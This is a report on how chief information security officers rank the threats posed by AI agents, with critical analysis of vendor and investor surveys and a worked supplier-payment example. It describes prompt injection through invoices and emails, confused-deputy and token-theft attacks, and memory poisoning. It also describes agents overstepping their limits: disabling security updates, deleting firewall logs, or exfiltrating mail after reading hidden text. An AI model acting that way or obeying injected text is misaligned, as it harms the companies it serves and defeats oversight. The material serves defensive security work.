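# How chief information security officers assess AI agents: the threats they put first and why they expect the problem to get harder

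## What is an AI agent, and what does a CISO have to protect when a company uses one?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices, and this work requires access to the company's documents, mail and production systems. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's information security, and therefore for much of what happens through that access.

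### How far the CISO's job covers AI

Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* lists detection, response, compliance and reporting as the CISO's established duties, and oversight of AI systems as the recent addition. Many large companies still have no CISO. Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion between December 2025 and February 2026, and 49% reported having one, up from 31% in 2023.

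Where a company has a CISO, the CISO's authority over AI is unclear. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs in July and August 2025 for *From Risk to Resilience in the AI Era* (2026), a report by the security-software vendor Splunk. It found that 96% were responsible for AI governance and risk management, but this does not establish who makes the final decisions. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) covers a report by the research firm IANS, which found that 65% of large organisations have a head of AI security but that accountability for AI governance remains unsettled. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Kitson, 2026) summarises findings from the security vendor Proofpoint that many CISOs also complain of too little support for the job.

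Deloitte proposes that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight. Under this proposal, the CISO would help define the security controls and escalation rules without becoming the default owner of the business outcome. For an agent that handles payments, the finance department would be responsible for whether the right suppliers get paid, and the CISO for whether an outsider can redirect the money. This division is harder to apply when the agent pays the wrong supplier and no outsider was involved.

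### What makes a system an agent

Six government cyber agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and (two of them) the United States, describe the parts of an agent in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). At the centre is an AI model, usually a large language model, which interprets the situation and selects the next action. Around it sit four other parts:

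- tools, meaning software functions the model can call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database;
- outside data sources, such as web search or a document store;
- memory, which carries information from one step or job to the next;
- a planning workflow, which breaks the goal into steps.

People can give such a system a loosely specified goal ("minimise downtime for this server" is the agencies' example) and a trigger that starts it. Some agents can also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

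The American definition is close to this one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools. NSA and CISA are also the two American agencies behind the six-agency guidance. The document calls these systems "SI agents" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The official terms may change again, as NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

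A chatbot produces text for a person to use. If it gets a supplier's bank account number wrong, the clerk who asked has a chance to notice before entering it in the payment system. An agent with access to that system enters the number itself, so the wrong number is already in the system by the time anyone checks. Both products may use the same model, but they differ in their tools and permissions. A chatbot that gains permission to send email is therefore an agent for security purposes, whatever the vendor calls it.

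*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI systems by autonomy. At level 0, the system gives a single response to a single request. At level 2, it uses tools according to preset logic, and at level 4 it plans, acts and learns continuously. The survey rates the security risk as minimal at level 0 and very high at level 4, because behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit. These ratings are judgements adapted from earlier academic and industry scales, not measurements.

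### An example: the supplier-payment agent

In this invented example, a manufacturer's finance department sets up an agent and instructs it to prepare every valid supplier invoice for payment by its due date. One of the suppliers is Harlow Castings. The table follows one invoice and marks the points that matter for security.

| Step | What happens | Does outside text come in? | Which credentials? | What changes? |
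|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email from Harlow arrives with an invoice for €18,400. The agent opens both. | Yes, the email and the attachment | The agent's mailbox login | Nothing |
| 2 | The agent finds Harlow's contract and reads the agreed price and bank account. | Some, since Harlow drafted parts of the contract | A token for the contract store | Nothing |
| 3 | The agent compares invoice and contract with its notes on earlier Harlow invoices. | Indirectly, since the notes draw on old emails | None | The agent's memory, when it adds a note |
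| 4 | The order number is missing, so the agent emails Harlow to ask for it. | Yes, in the reply | The mailbox login, with the right to send | A message leaves the company |
| 5 | The agent creates a payment of €18,400, marked as awaiting release. | No | An account in the payment system | A new payment record |
| 6 | A finance clerk checks the payment and releases it. | No | The clerk's own login | Money leaves the company |

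An integration is a connection that lets the agent read from or act on another system (here, the mailbox, the contract store and the payment system). Many companies build integrations with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The login, token and account in the fourth column are non-human identities, which means only software uses them. Step 6 is human approval, a control that requires a person to agree before a given action goes ahead.

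The possible damage depends heavily on what those accounts allow. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, the agent should be able to read contracts but not edit them, and to create payments but not release them. The outside text in the third column is the other weak point because it can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Security specialists call the injection indirect when it is in something the agent reads while working, such as Harlow's attachment.

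A CISO would turn all this into a threat model, which states what the company wants to protect, who or what threatens it, how the harm could happen, and what would result. For example, one threat to the company's money is that anyone who can email the accounts mailbox could send an invoice containing text that leads the agent to pay the wrong account. The agent could also leak confidential contract prices in the email of step 4. A thief could copy the token from step 2 and use it without the agent. False entries in the agent's notes could distort how it handles next month's invoices, and if the agent can write to its own logs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct any of these events. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that agents are attractive targets because they gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place.

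Their guidance describes a similar scenario with looser permissions. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and modifies contracts and approves payments without setting off alerts. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer permissions gets to act on their behalf using its own.

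The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this advice rules out the manufacturer's payment agent. A CISO who cannot persuade the finance department to give up the agent still has to decide which columns of the table to restrict.

### Three channels of risk

In the scenario above, an attacker works through the company's agent. Two other kinds of risk need separate treatment, and *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) offers a simple scheme for telling them apart. The scheme divides risks differently from the agencies, which sort them by where in the system they originate (privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability).

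**Attackers can use agents too.** A criminal can have an agent read Harlow's website, job adverts and public documents, then draft a convincing email saying that Harlow has changed banks. The email targets the manufacturer's clerk, so the manufacturer can be attacked even if it has no agents of its own. Koch expects such attacks to become more common, better personalised and possible with less skill, and expects companies to have less time to patch newly published flaws. The defences are mostly familiar ones applied faster: phishing-resistant logins, quick patching, better detection and recovery plans that work. To check the change of bank account, the clerk should ring Harlow on a number the manufacturer already had.

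**Attacks on the company's own agents.** Attackers get in through the agent's credentials, memory, tools or connectors. They might plant instructions in the invoice or steal the token for the contract store. Training the clerk to spot suspicious emails does little when only the agent reads the email. Koch's list of controls starts with an inventory of agents, followed by least privilege, protection of keys and passwords, monitoring while the agent runs, and rules for connectors. The inventory belongs first because a security team can't restrict agents it doesn't know about, known as shadow agents.

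**A company's agent can do harm with no attacker involved.** The agent was told to have every valid invoice ready by its due date. If Harlow and the manufacturer are still arguing about a price, the agent might treat the dispute as settled to meet the date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. A filter for malicious text catches nothing in these cases because there is no malicious text, and every login is genuine. Koch recommends human approval, tools with firm limits, testing before use, records of each action and a way to undo it. CISOs already know a human version of this problem as insider risk, the risk of harm from someone or something with legitimate access.

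Some controls serve more than one channel. Barring an agent from releasing payments, for example, stops it from releasing a wrong one, whether the cause is an attacker or a badly worded goal. One incident can also involve two channels, as when a criminal's agent writes the invoice that hijacks the manufacturer's agent. The scheme only sorts risks. Koch, an independent researcher, built it from agency assessments, industry reports and earlier studies without running an experiment, so a CISO can't use it to tell which channel will cause the largest losses.

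US agencies have started to distinguish attacks from malfunctions in their procedures. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, such as making unauthorised financial transactions. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so a prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. These practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that deploy such agents may also apply them. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a similar division in its general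 guide to incident response, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

The distinction is harder to apply during an incident than to define. If €18,400 goes to the wrong account, the payment log shows that the agent created the payment under its own identity and the clerk released it, whether or not an attacker was involved. Someone has to check the original email and attachment to tell which happened, and until then the company does not know which defence failed.

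### Securing agents and using agents for security

Security teams also run their own agents, mostly in the security operations centre (SOC), where analysts watch for and investigate alerts. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that sort phishing reports, pull extra logs when a first detection looks serious, and begin to contain an intrusion. Using agents for defence is a separate subject from whether the payment agent is safe. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 also separates the two, with focus areas for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks.

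Surveys of CISOs often don't distinguish agents that do security work from agents that the company needs protection from. The chapter on agents in Splunk's *The CISO Report* is largely about the first kind, and the top concern there, shared by 83% of respondents, was the effect of hallucinations (a model's false but plausible output) on that work, such as missed alerts. The same chapter reports that 78% are creating dedicated security teams for AI agents, which sounds like a measure to protect the company from its agents. The report's summary page lists the 78% directly above the 39% who are exploring agentic AI for their own security functions, without marking the change of subject.

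In a newer survey by the security startup Strike48, 74% of 534 security and IT leaders had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. Respondents were in the UK, Canada and the US, at organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function. The 74% figure can cause the same confusion because it counts adoption by security teams, and a respondent could truthfully answer yes without having any list of the agents that finance or sales are running. A SOC agent that can cut machines off the network or lock accounts also holds powerful credentials, so each one a CISO deploys is another agent to secure.

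## How high do CISOs rank agentic AI among their problems, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

In most recent surveys, CISOs put AI at or near the top of their concerns, and securing the company's own agents is among the leading concerns in the few surveys that list it separately. It is much less clear whether securing agents comes first. Most of the surveys come from firms that sell security products or invest in the companies that make them, and some of the best-known figures aren't about agents.

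### The most quoted surveys

Venture investors produced two of the surveys that come up most often. *AI, Risk, and the Road Ahead* (Team8, 2025) reports the results of a yearly survey by Team8, a Tel Aviv fund that, according to Insurance Journal (2025), focuses on cybersecurity among other fields. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) reports on a survey by the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Splunk's CISO survey and a poll by the security news site Dark Reading came out between the two.

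| Survey | Date | Who answered | What they had to judge | Leading result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team8 | Published July 2025 | Over 110 security leaders | Their most pressing problems | Securing AI agents, 37% or 39% | Venture fund |
| Splunk | Asked July and August 2025, published February 2026 | 650 CISOs | How big a challenge each of several things is | Attackers' sophistication, 95% | Security-software vendor |
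| Dark Reading | Around January 2026 | The site's readers | Which of four predictions they favoured | Agentic AI, 48% | News site |
| Zhang and Colby | Published October 2026 | 100 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 employees | Priorities for 2027 and, from memory, for 2026 | The seven most-selected initiatives for 2027 all involve AI | Venture firm |

Team8's own summary and Cybersecurity Dive both give 37% for securing agents. The 39% that others quote appears in a ranked list of nine problems in FIR Risk Advisory's *110 CISOs Told Us What Keeps Them Up at Night* (2025). Governing employees' use of AI came second at 36%, so with about 110 respondents, agents led by only one to three people. Preventing data leaks got 33%, and vulnerability management (the routine work of finding and fixing flaws) got 24%. The nine percentages add up to 245, so respondents could name several problems each.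 The figure for agents is therefore the share of security leaders who put them anywhere on a short list, and it can't be used to work out how many put them first.

Splunk's 95% is the share of respondents who called the growing sophistication of attackers a moderate or significant challenge, so it doesn't measure concern about agents. Splunk writes that this sophistication poses the "greatest threat" to CISOs' strategies, but respondents could give the same rating to every item in the chart, and 89% gave it to the pace of technological change and 76% to shifting regulation.

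The Andreessen Horowitz survey is better evidence that agent security has moved up CISOs' list of priorities, although "all seven involve AI" covers both securing AI and using it for security work. Automating the security operations center (SOC) got the most first-place votes. Some CISOs gave first place to offensive security (attacking your own systems to find the weak points) or to fixing flaws faster, and others to securing their company's AI deployments. Team8's list also mixes the two. FIR Risk Advisory counts five of its nine problems as AI-related, and one of those, at 28%, is using AI in the SOC.

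Trent (2026), in a blog post also called *The New Security Agenda*, gives more of the Andreessen Horowitz survey's results on agents. Within 12 months, 45% of the CISOs plan to buy or upgrade security for internal AI agents, compared with 42% for offensive security and 38% for AI governance. The survey had 100 respondents, so the gap between first and second place is three people. Trent also lists agent security among the three priorities that grew most.

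Rodin, who runs Agen.co, a company that sells governance for agents, puts that growth at 28 percentage points in *Securing AI Agents Necessitates Autonomous Governance*. This is the increase in the share of CISOs who put internal agent security among their top five priorities. Without the starting share, it could mean a rise from 10% to 38% or from 40% to 68%.

Zhang and Colby also surveyed CISOs only once, asking them to recall their 2026 priorities, rather than surveying them in two successive years. Vulnerability management and SIEM (software that collects logs and raises alerts) topped the recalled list. This is hard to reconcile with Team8's finding from July 2025 that AI risk already ranked above vulnerability management. The two groups of CISOs may differ, and a pressing problem is not the same as a planned initiative. But after a year of hearing about agents, CISOs may also remember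 their old plans as more traditional than they were, in which case the real shift was smaller than 28 points.

### How a reader poll became a survey of 500 CISOs

The Dark Reading poll is the source of the claim that 48% of CISOs regard agentic AI as the top attack vector, meaning the main way attackers will get in. OODA Loop's *2026: The Year Agentic AI Becomes the Attack-Surface Poster Child* reproduces the site's account of how the poll came about. In December 2025, experts sent Dark Reading's reporters their predictions for the coming year. Three journalists discussed the predictions in a video, and the site then asked its readers to vote on the four most common ones.

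Kiteworks' *Agentic AI: Biggest Enterprise Security Threat for 2026* lists the other three options as deepfakes, boards recognising cyber risk, and passwordless logins. Only deepfakes are a method of attack, so they were the only real alternative to agentic AI as the top attack vector.

The claim grew as others repeated it:

- Kiteworks, a vendor of data security software, attributes the 48% to "cybersecurity professionals", and Claw Times cites the poll by way of Kiteworks.
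- SecureAuth, a vendor whose chief executive had contributed to Dark Reading's predictions coverage, writes that agents will become the "primary cyber targets". A target is what attackers are after, while a vector is how they get to it.
- *The Agent Governance Stack*, a blog post, has agents ranking ahead of ransomware and supply chain compromise, neither of which is among the options Kiteworks lists.
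- CallSphere's *Dark Reading: 2026 Is the Year AI Agents Become the Attack Surface* turns the voters into "48% of CISOs" and describes a survey of 500 CISOs. CallSphere's *2026 Is the Year Agentic AI Becomes the Top Attack Surface* also credits Dark Reading with the finding that 88% had suffered an incident involving agents.

The poll shows only that nearly half of the readers who voted, some of whom may have been CISOs, picked the same prediction from a list of four.

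### Who pays and who answers

Companies that sponsor surveys tend to report a need for what they sell. Okta sells identity software, and its *Global CISO Insights 2026* concludes from a survey of more than 300 CISOs and security executives that identity infrastructure is "both the problem and the solution". NetFoundry sells secure connections between machines, and its chief executive says in an article on its survey, Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026), that security leaders are urgently looking for the kind of approach his company offers.

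Investors also have an interest in what these surveys find. The venture firm Felicis found in its survey that CISOs want a single product to see and govern every agent, and calls this the "most underserved subcategory". Lightspeed, another venture firm, uses its survey to show which kinds of product offer the best opportunities for founders, and publishes it with a list of security companies, some of which it has backed.

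A sponsor influences which questions a survey asks more than whether CISOs answer them truthfully. A CISO who has no list of the company's agents can say so to Okta as truthfully as to anyone else, but a survey about identity can't show that backups are a bigger problem.

The respondents aren't a random sample of CISOs either. Team8's survey is named after the CISO Village, a private community that Team8 runs, and executives who join an investor's community are probably more interested in new technology than most. The headline figure in NetFoundry's survey depends partly on the mix of job titles the sponsor recruited, because 60% of chief technology officers named infrastructure security as a key issue but only 41% of CISOs did.

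Some figures also rest on far fewer people than the headline sample. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026 with the expert network GLG. BCG reports in its article on the results that only 23% of respondents monitor or log what their agents do. BCG's slides, *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), show that 70 people answered the question on such controls, so 23% is about 16 people.

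### "Concerned", "agent" and "incident"

In NetFoundry's survey, 90% of respondents were concerned about employees using unapproved AI tools. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from Darktrace, another vendor, reports that 92% were concerned about agents. It is easy to say yes to such a question, and a security chief who said no would look careless. Graded answers are somewhat more informative. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 73% of CISOs were "very" or "critically" concerned, based on a vendor's survey of more than 160 security leaders. But a respondent can be critically concerned about many things at once, whereas a ranking forces a choice, so Team8's 37% is better evidence of how high CISOs rank the problem than Darktrace's 92%.

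The term "agent" is a harder problem, because the surveys disagree about how many companies have agents. Team8 reported that nearly 70% of enterprises had them in production in July 2025. In October 2026, according to Trent, 55% of the CISOs Andreessen Horowitz surveyed had MCP servers or agent integrations in production. A month later, Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) cited a finding by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks that 99% of organisations used agents for "autonomous or semiautonomous actions" in their development pipelines.

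Agents can't have become rarer and then nearly universal within 16 months, so these surveys must differ in what they count or which companies they cover. A coding assistant that proposes changes for a developer to accept could count as semi-autonomous, but it poses a much smaller security problem than the supplier-payment agent. When a survey doesn't define "agent", two CISOs who both worry about agents may be thinking of quite different systems.

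Incident rates vary even more. A survey on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent. NeuralTrust reports one in five. Vorlon's *99% of Organizations Were Hit by a SaaS or AI Ecosystem Security Incident in 2025* (2026), based on a survey of 500 American security leaders, reports one in three. The closest figure in its detailed results is the 30.4% who experienced "suspicious activity involving AI agents", which can include false alarms. The 99% in the title covers any incident in a company's online software or AI systems. Vorlon, which sells a product for securing both, also calls these organisations "breached".

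BCG's statement that 89% of companies reported AI-enabled attacks has a similar weakness. The chart behind it combines attacks by outsiders, such as AI-written phishing, with careless behaviour by the company's own staff, such as using unapproved AI tools or pasting confidential data into them. Few people would call the staff behaviour an attack, even when it leaks data.

### Surveys by people with less to sell

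The closest thing to a disinterested survey of the subject comes from two security practitioners, Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu. They asked more than 300 security professionals how their organisations secure AI, and published the questions and data with the results. The survey supports their AI Defense Matrix, a free framework for matching security controls to AI systems. They also maintain a catalogue of AI security products, so they have some connection to the market. They recruited respondents through AI Defense Matrix's open invitation, which probably attracted people who already cared about the topic.

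Zeltser (2026) writes in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that respondents worried most about the data that flows through an agent while it runs, including prompts, retrieved documents and memory, and about the identities that agents use to log in. Both are part of an agent's ordinary operation, and they correspond to the columns for outside text and credentials in the payment example. Respondents most often secured AI with the general-purpose tools they already had and least often with special AI security products, a finding that a vendor of such products would have had little reason to put first.

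Where AI-generated code ranks depends heavily on the survey question. Almost nobody in Zeltser and Yu's survey named it as their greatest worry, yet nearly half of Andreessen Horowitz's CISOs, by Trent's account, rank the security of AI-written code among their top five priorities. Both results can be true, because a company may spend heavily on a problem it knows how to handle, and a person asked for their greatest worry will leave out their fourth and fifth.

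Zeltser and Yu asked only about AI, so their survey can't place agents against ransomware or cloud security. Three broader surveys do compare AI with other matters, but none of them isolates the task of securing agents:

- RH-ISAC, through which retail and hospitality companies share information about threats, surveyed over 200 CISOs with IANS. AI led their concerns at 71%, according to RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk*.
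- The professional association ISACA polled 2,963 people in security, audit and related fields about what would keep them up at night in 2026. AI-driven threats and deepfakes came first at 59%, which is a fear of what attackers will do with AI. Failing to detect or respond to a breach followed at 36%.
- ETR, a market research firm, reported in March 2026 that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top budget priority of 517 security leaders. The data protection problem that respondents found hardest (36%) was keeping sensitive data out of AI prompts, and this arises with ordinary chatbots too.

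These organisations have different interests and surveyed different people, so sponsorship does not easily explain why they agree that AI is now a leading concern. The narrower claim, that securing agents is a leading concern alongside the traditional ones, depends on Team8 and Andreessen Horowitz, investors who gain if companies spend more on new kinds of security. Zeltser and Yu had no product to promote, and agents' data and identities ranked first in their survey, which makes the claim more believable. On this evidence, I would put agent security among CISOs' top handful of problems, but not first.

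### What the budgets add

Spending is a better measure of CISOs' priorities than worry, since a CISO who spends money on one problem has less for others. But survey estimates of budget growth differ. Hildreth (2025), in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*, reports that security budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025, down from 8% the year before and the lowest rate in five years. BCG reports 12% for the same year. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* puts the IANS sample at 587 CISOs, nearly twice BCG's. Differences in company size or country could explain part of the gap.

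Planned increases in security budgets look larger than actual ones. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) covers a survey of 750 IT decision-makers for the security vendor Exabeam, in which 95% planned to raise their security budgets in 2026 and 74% expected double-digit growth. By September, SecurityInfoWatch's article on a budget benchmark was headlined *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz's finding that 87% of its CISOs expect higher spending in 2027 is also a forecast.

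Team8's survey looks reliable on one point, CISOs' budgets. It found that 52% of CISOs had a budget increase in 2025, down from 70% in 2024. A larger survey by IANS, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*, found a similar drop, from 62% to 47%. Team8 also invests in security companies, so it has no obvious reason to report that customers' budgets are tightening. Both facts make it less likely that Team8's sample is badly unrepresentative, at least on budgets.

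The surveys agree more about new spending. BCG, Exabeam, Andreessen Horowitz and the September benchmark all list AI as a main reason for it. But they combine spending on securing AI with spending on AI tools for defence, and sometimes with spending on resisting attackers who use AI. Exabeam's respondents named AI as the first item they would cut if money got tight, so its place in the budget may be less secure than the growth suggests.

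These figures don't directly measure spending on agents. More than half of BCG's respondents plan to spend more on cloud security, data security and threat intelligence, but BCG's list of over two dozen product categories has no entry for securing AI agents. A CISO who pays for tighter control of the payment agent's logins would presumably count that under identity management. Since most companies in Zeltser and Yu's survey rely on tools they already own, much of the money for agents may be counted in such older categories. The closest to a direct measure is the 45% of CISOs surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz who plan to buy or upgrade agent security within a year, by autumn 2027.

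## Which threats from agents do CISOs put first?

Security staff most often name the exposure of sensitive data. They tend to describe the harm to the company, while the main expert lists describe how an attack or failure would happen. Both security staff and experts worry about giving agents too much access, but CISOs give more weight to knowing which agents exist and who is responsible for them.

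### The order security staff give

The most detailed ranking comes from the Darktrace survey. According to BetaNews' *Over 75 percent of cybersecurity professionals worry about AI agent risks*, the sample was more than 1,500 cybersecurity professionals worldwide, a wider group than CISOs. Darktrace reports their top concerns about the use of AI in their computing environment:

| Concern | Share |
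|---|---|
| Exposure of sensitive data | 61% |
| Possible violations of data security and privacy | 56% |
| Misuse or abuse of AI tools | 51% |
| Software vulnerabilities in AI tools | 49% |
| Unauthorised access to or use of AI tools | 39% |
| Attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning | 34% |
| Supply chain risks in AI components | 23% |
| Employees adopting AI without approval | 19% |

The question covers all AI, so the 61% can reflect concern about employees pasting customer lists into chatbots as well as agents leaking data. The order of concerns also varies by country. More than 70% of respondents in the US, the UK and Brazil were concerned about data exposure, while those in Italy and the United Arab Emirates worried more about breaking regulations.

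Darktrace published its survey on the same day it launched a product that shows companies what data their AI tools and agents can reach, so it had a commercial interest in data exposure ranking first. But respondents to Zeltser and Yu's survey, which was not tied to a product, also worried most about the data flowing through a running agent, so sponsorship is probably not the only reason data exposure came first.

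Unapproved AI's last-place ranking is less certain. Only 19% named it as a top concern, compared with 90% in NetFoundry's survey, which measured concern about unapproved AI on its own.

The first two entries in the table are harms. "Misuse" is closer to an event, but it doesn't specify who misuses the tool or how. The entries closest to routes of attack, poisoning and the supply chain, are sixth and seventh, and prompt injection isn't listed by name. Respondents who fear prompt injection could have chosen data exposure, its likely result, so its absence from the list doesn't mean they think it is minor.

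### Why a CISO may start from the harm

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Chris Betz, Google Cloud's CISO, thinks security leaders must now be able to explain risk clearly to boards and senior management. It is much harder for a board to decide how much to spend on protecting an agent's memory from being poisoned than on keeping contract prices confidential.

Legal duties also often depend on the harm rather than its cause. If the supplier-payment agent leaks personal data, the company may have to notify a regulator whether an attack or a badly chosen setting led to the leak.

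Security training encourages the same habit. The field's traditional goals are confidentiality (only the right people can see the data), integrity (nobody has wrongly changed it) and availability (systems work when people need them). *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025), a framework written partly for CISOs, adds accountability because agents act without direct supervision. All four goals describe what a company wants to preserve, regardless of what threatens it.

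Data exposure may also come first because it can happen without an attacker. In The Decoder's *Google Cloud COO says AI security belongs in the boardroom*, Francis de Souza, the company's chief operating officer, warns that agents find forgotten data stores such as old SharePoint servers. In Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, the product executive Michael Gerstenhaber describes an agent that has to compare the cost of two generations of Google's AI chips. The agent needs a highly restricted price list to do this, so the company must either give it access or do without the answer.

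Starting from the harm doesn't show what to fix. Harlow's contract prices could leak because of hidden text in an invoice, a stolen token or an agent that attaches the wrong file. A filter for malicious text would help only with the first.

### What CISOs said in private

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026) summarises three closed meetings the group held for security leaders that year, in San Francisco in May and in New York and Washington in June. Hundreds of people attended, from large banks, small educational institutions, retailers, healthcare and government, and the organisers expected everyone to take part. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

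The summary is based on handwritten notes, which the alliance's chief analyst admits have gaps, and the alliance warns readers not to treat it as a formal survey. The summary can show which problems came up repeatedly, but not what percentage of CISOs hold a particular view. Much of the discussion was about attackers using AI to find software flaws, and agents inside the company were one of several other recurring subjects.

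Participants at all three meetings called an inventory of agents a basic requirement. It should record which agents exist, who created them, what data and systems they can reach, and what they are allowed to do. The payment agent's entry would list the finance department as its creator, its access to the mailbox and contract store, and its permission to create payments but not release them. Such an entry is harder to compile for an agent that an employee built without telling the IT department.

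Participants also found that identity systems designed for people don't suit agents well, because agents can work at large scale and create sub-agents. They discussed how to apply least privilege to agents, apparently assuming that companies should. The Washington meeting went into the most technical detail, including how to give agents cryptographic identities and retire unneeded agents.

Participants in the meetings argued that, for AI that does security work, the "harness" (the prompts, rules and connections around a model) matters as much as the choice of model. If the same holds for a company's other agents, a CISO can reduce risk by restricting tools and permissions without waiting for a safer model.

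Participants couldn't settle whether an agent is an asset, an extension of the person who created it, or something that needs its own category. If a payment agent is an extension of the clerk who set it up, it might inherit the clerk's permissions, including the right to release payments. Someone still has to decide what the agent may do if it is an asset like a server.

The CISOs also did not settle how to assign and enforce accountability when an agent causes harm. An inventory of agents helps by recording who created each one, but that person may not have chosen the model, approved the permissions or written the email that misled the agent.

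### What Google Cloud's CISO worries about

Betz gave his own account in November 2026. *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security* (Zorz, 2026) summarises his main concern as being able to trace, audit and reverse every agent action. For agents that defend networks, he wants a person to be able to understand any decision within 60 seconds and reverse it within 30 seconds.

That standard would be hard to meet in finance. The manufacturer can cancel a payment awaiting release, but once the money has left, getting it back depends on banks and the recipient. If reversibility is the priority, the clerk's approval in step 6 matters more than any later check.

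In July, Infosecurity Magazine had asked Betz about Google Cloud's most pressing challenge, and he spoke about using AI to defend against AI (*Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*). Because the two interviews asked different questions, they don't show that he changed his mind.

Daryl Pereira, who heads Google Cloud's CISO office for Asia-Pacific, was more specific about how attacks work. Chatterjee, in *‘Narrative that frontier AI gives threat actors advantage is flawed’*, asked him how to prevent incidents with rogue agents. He began with a governance framework and, ideally, an internal AI committee, then described guardrails that isolate agents and set boundaries to stop them from acting on hidden content in data. So security leaders do think about routes of attack when asked about controls, and part of the contrast with the experts may come from what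 surveys ask. Google also sells tools for building and governing agents, and these few accounts from one company can't represent CISOs in general.

### The experts' lists

Specialists who investigate or test attacks usually identify threats by the route an attacker takes. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, singles out indirect prompt injection and compromise of the AI supply chain. Two broader lists are meant to cover the full range of threats.

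The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies use five categories and illustrate them with cases like these:

- **Privilege:** a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, although it needs only those of the person asking.
- **Design and configuration:** a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises an attached scheduling tool can keep using the old approval, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
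- **Behaviour:** a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no authority to order that.
- **Structure:** several agents keep passing an unclear task to each other until the system runs short of capacity. They then accept each other's false output as true.
- **Accountability:** several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the scattered logs don't reveal which of them caused the error.

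The categories overlap. The update agent could delete the logs only because it had write access across the file system, so the behaviour example is also a privilege problem. A CISO who assigns each category to a different team could leave no team responsible for such a case.

The agencies refer companies to a more detailed set of threats from OWASP, a security organisation best known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP (2025) published its top ten for agentic applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work and input from over 100 contributors. Its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Security vendors also contributed, and one of the list's leaders works for the vendor Tenable, so people with commercial interests were involved here too.

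*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example for each category. Sotiropoulos co-leads the OWASP list, and his slides show it as a release candidate.

| OWASP category | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email thread makes an assistant send old messages and attachments to an outsider when a user asks for a summary |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent told to "clean old items" deletes valid records because an attacker's input presents them as old |
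| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token passes to a lesser agent during a handover, and an attacker uses that agent to make private code public |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker's data makes a connected code-repository tool return suggestions that the agent follows as instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | An agent visits a web page that tells it to download and run a script, and it does |
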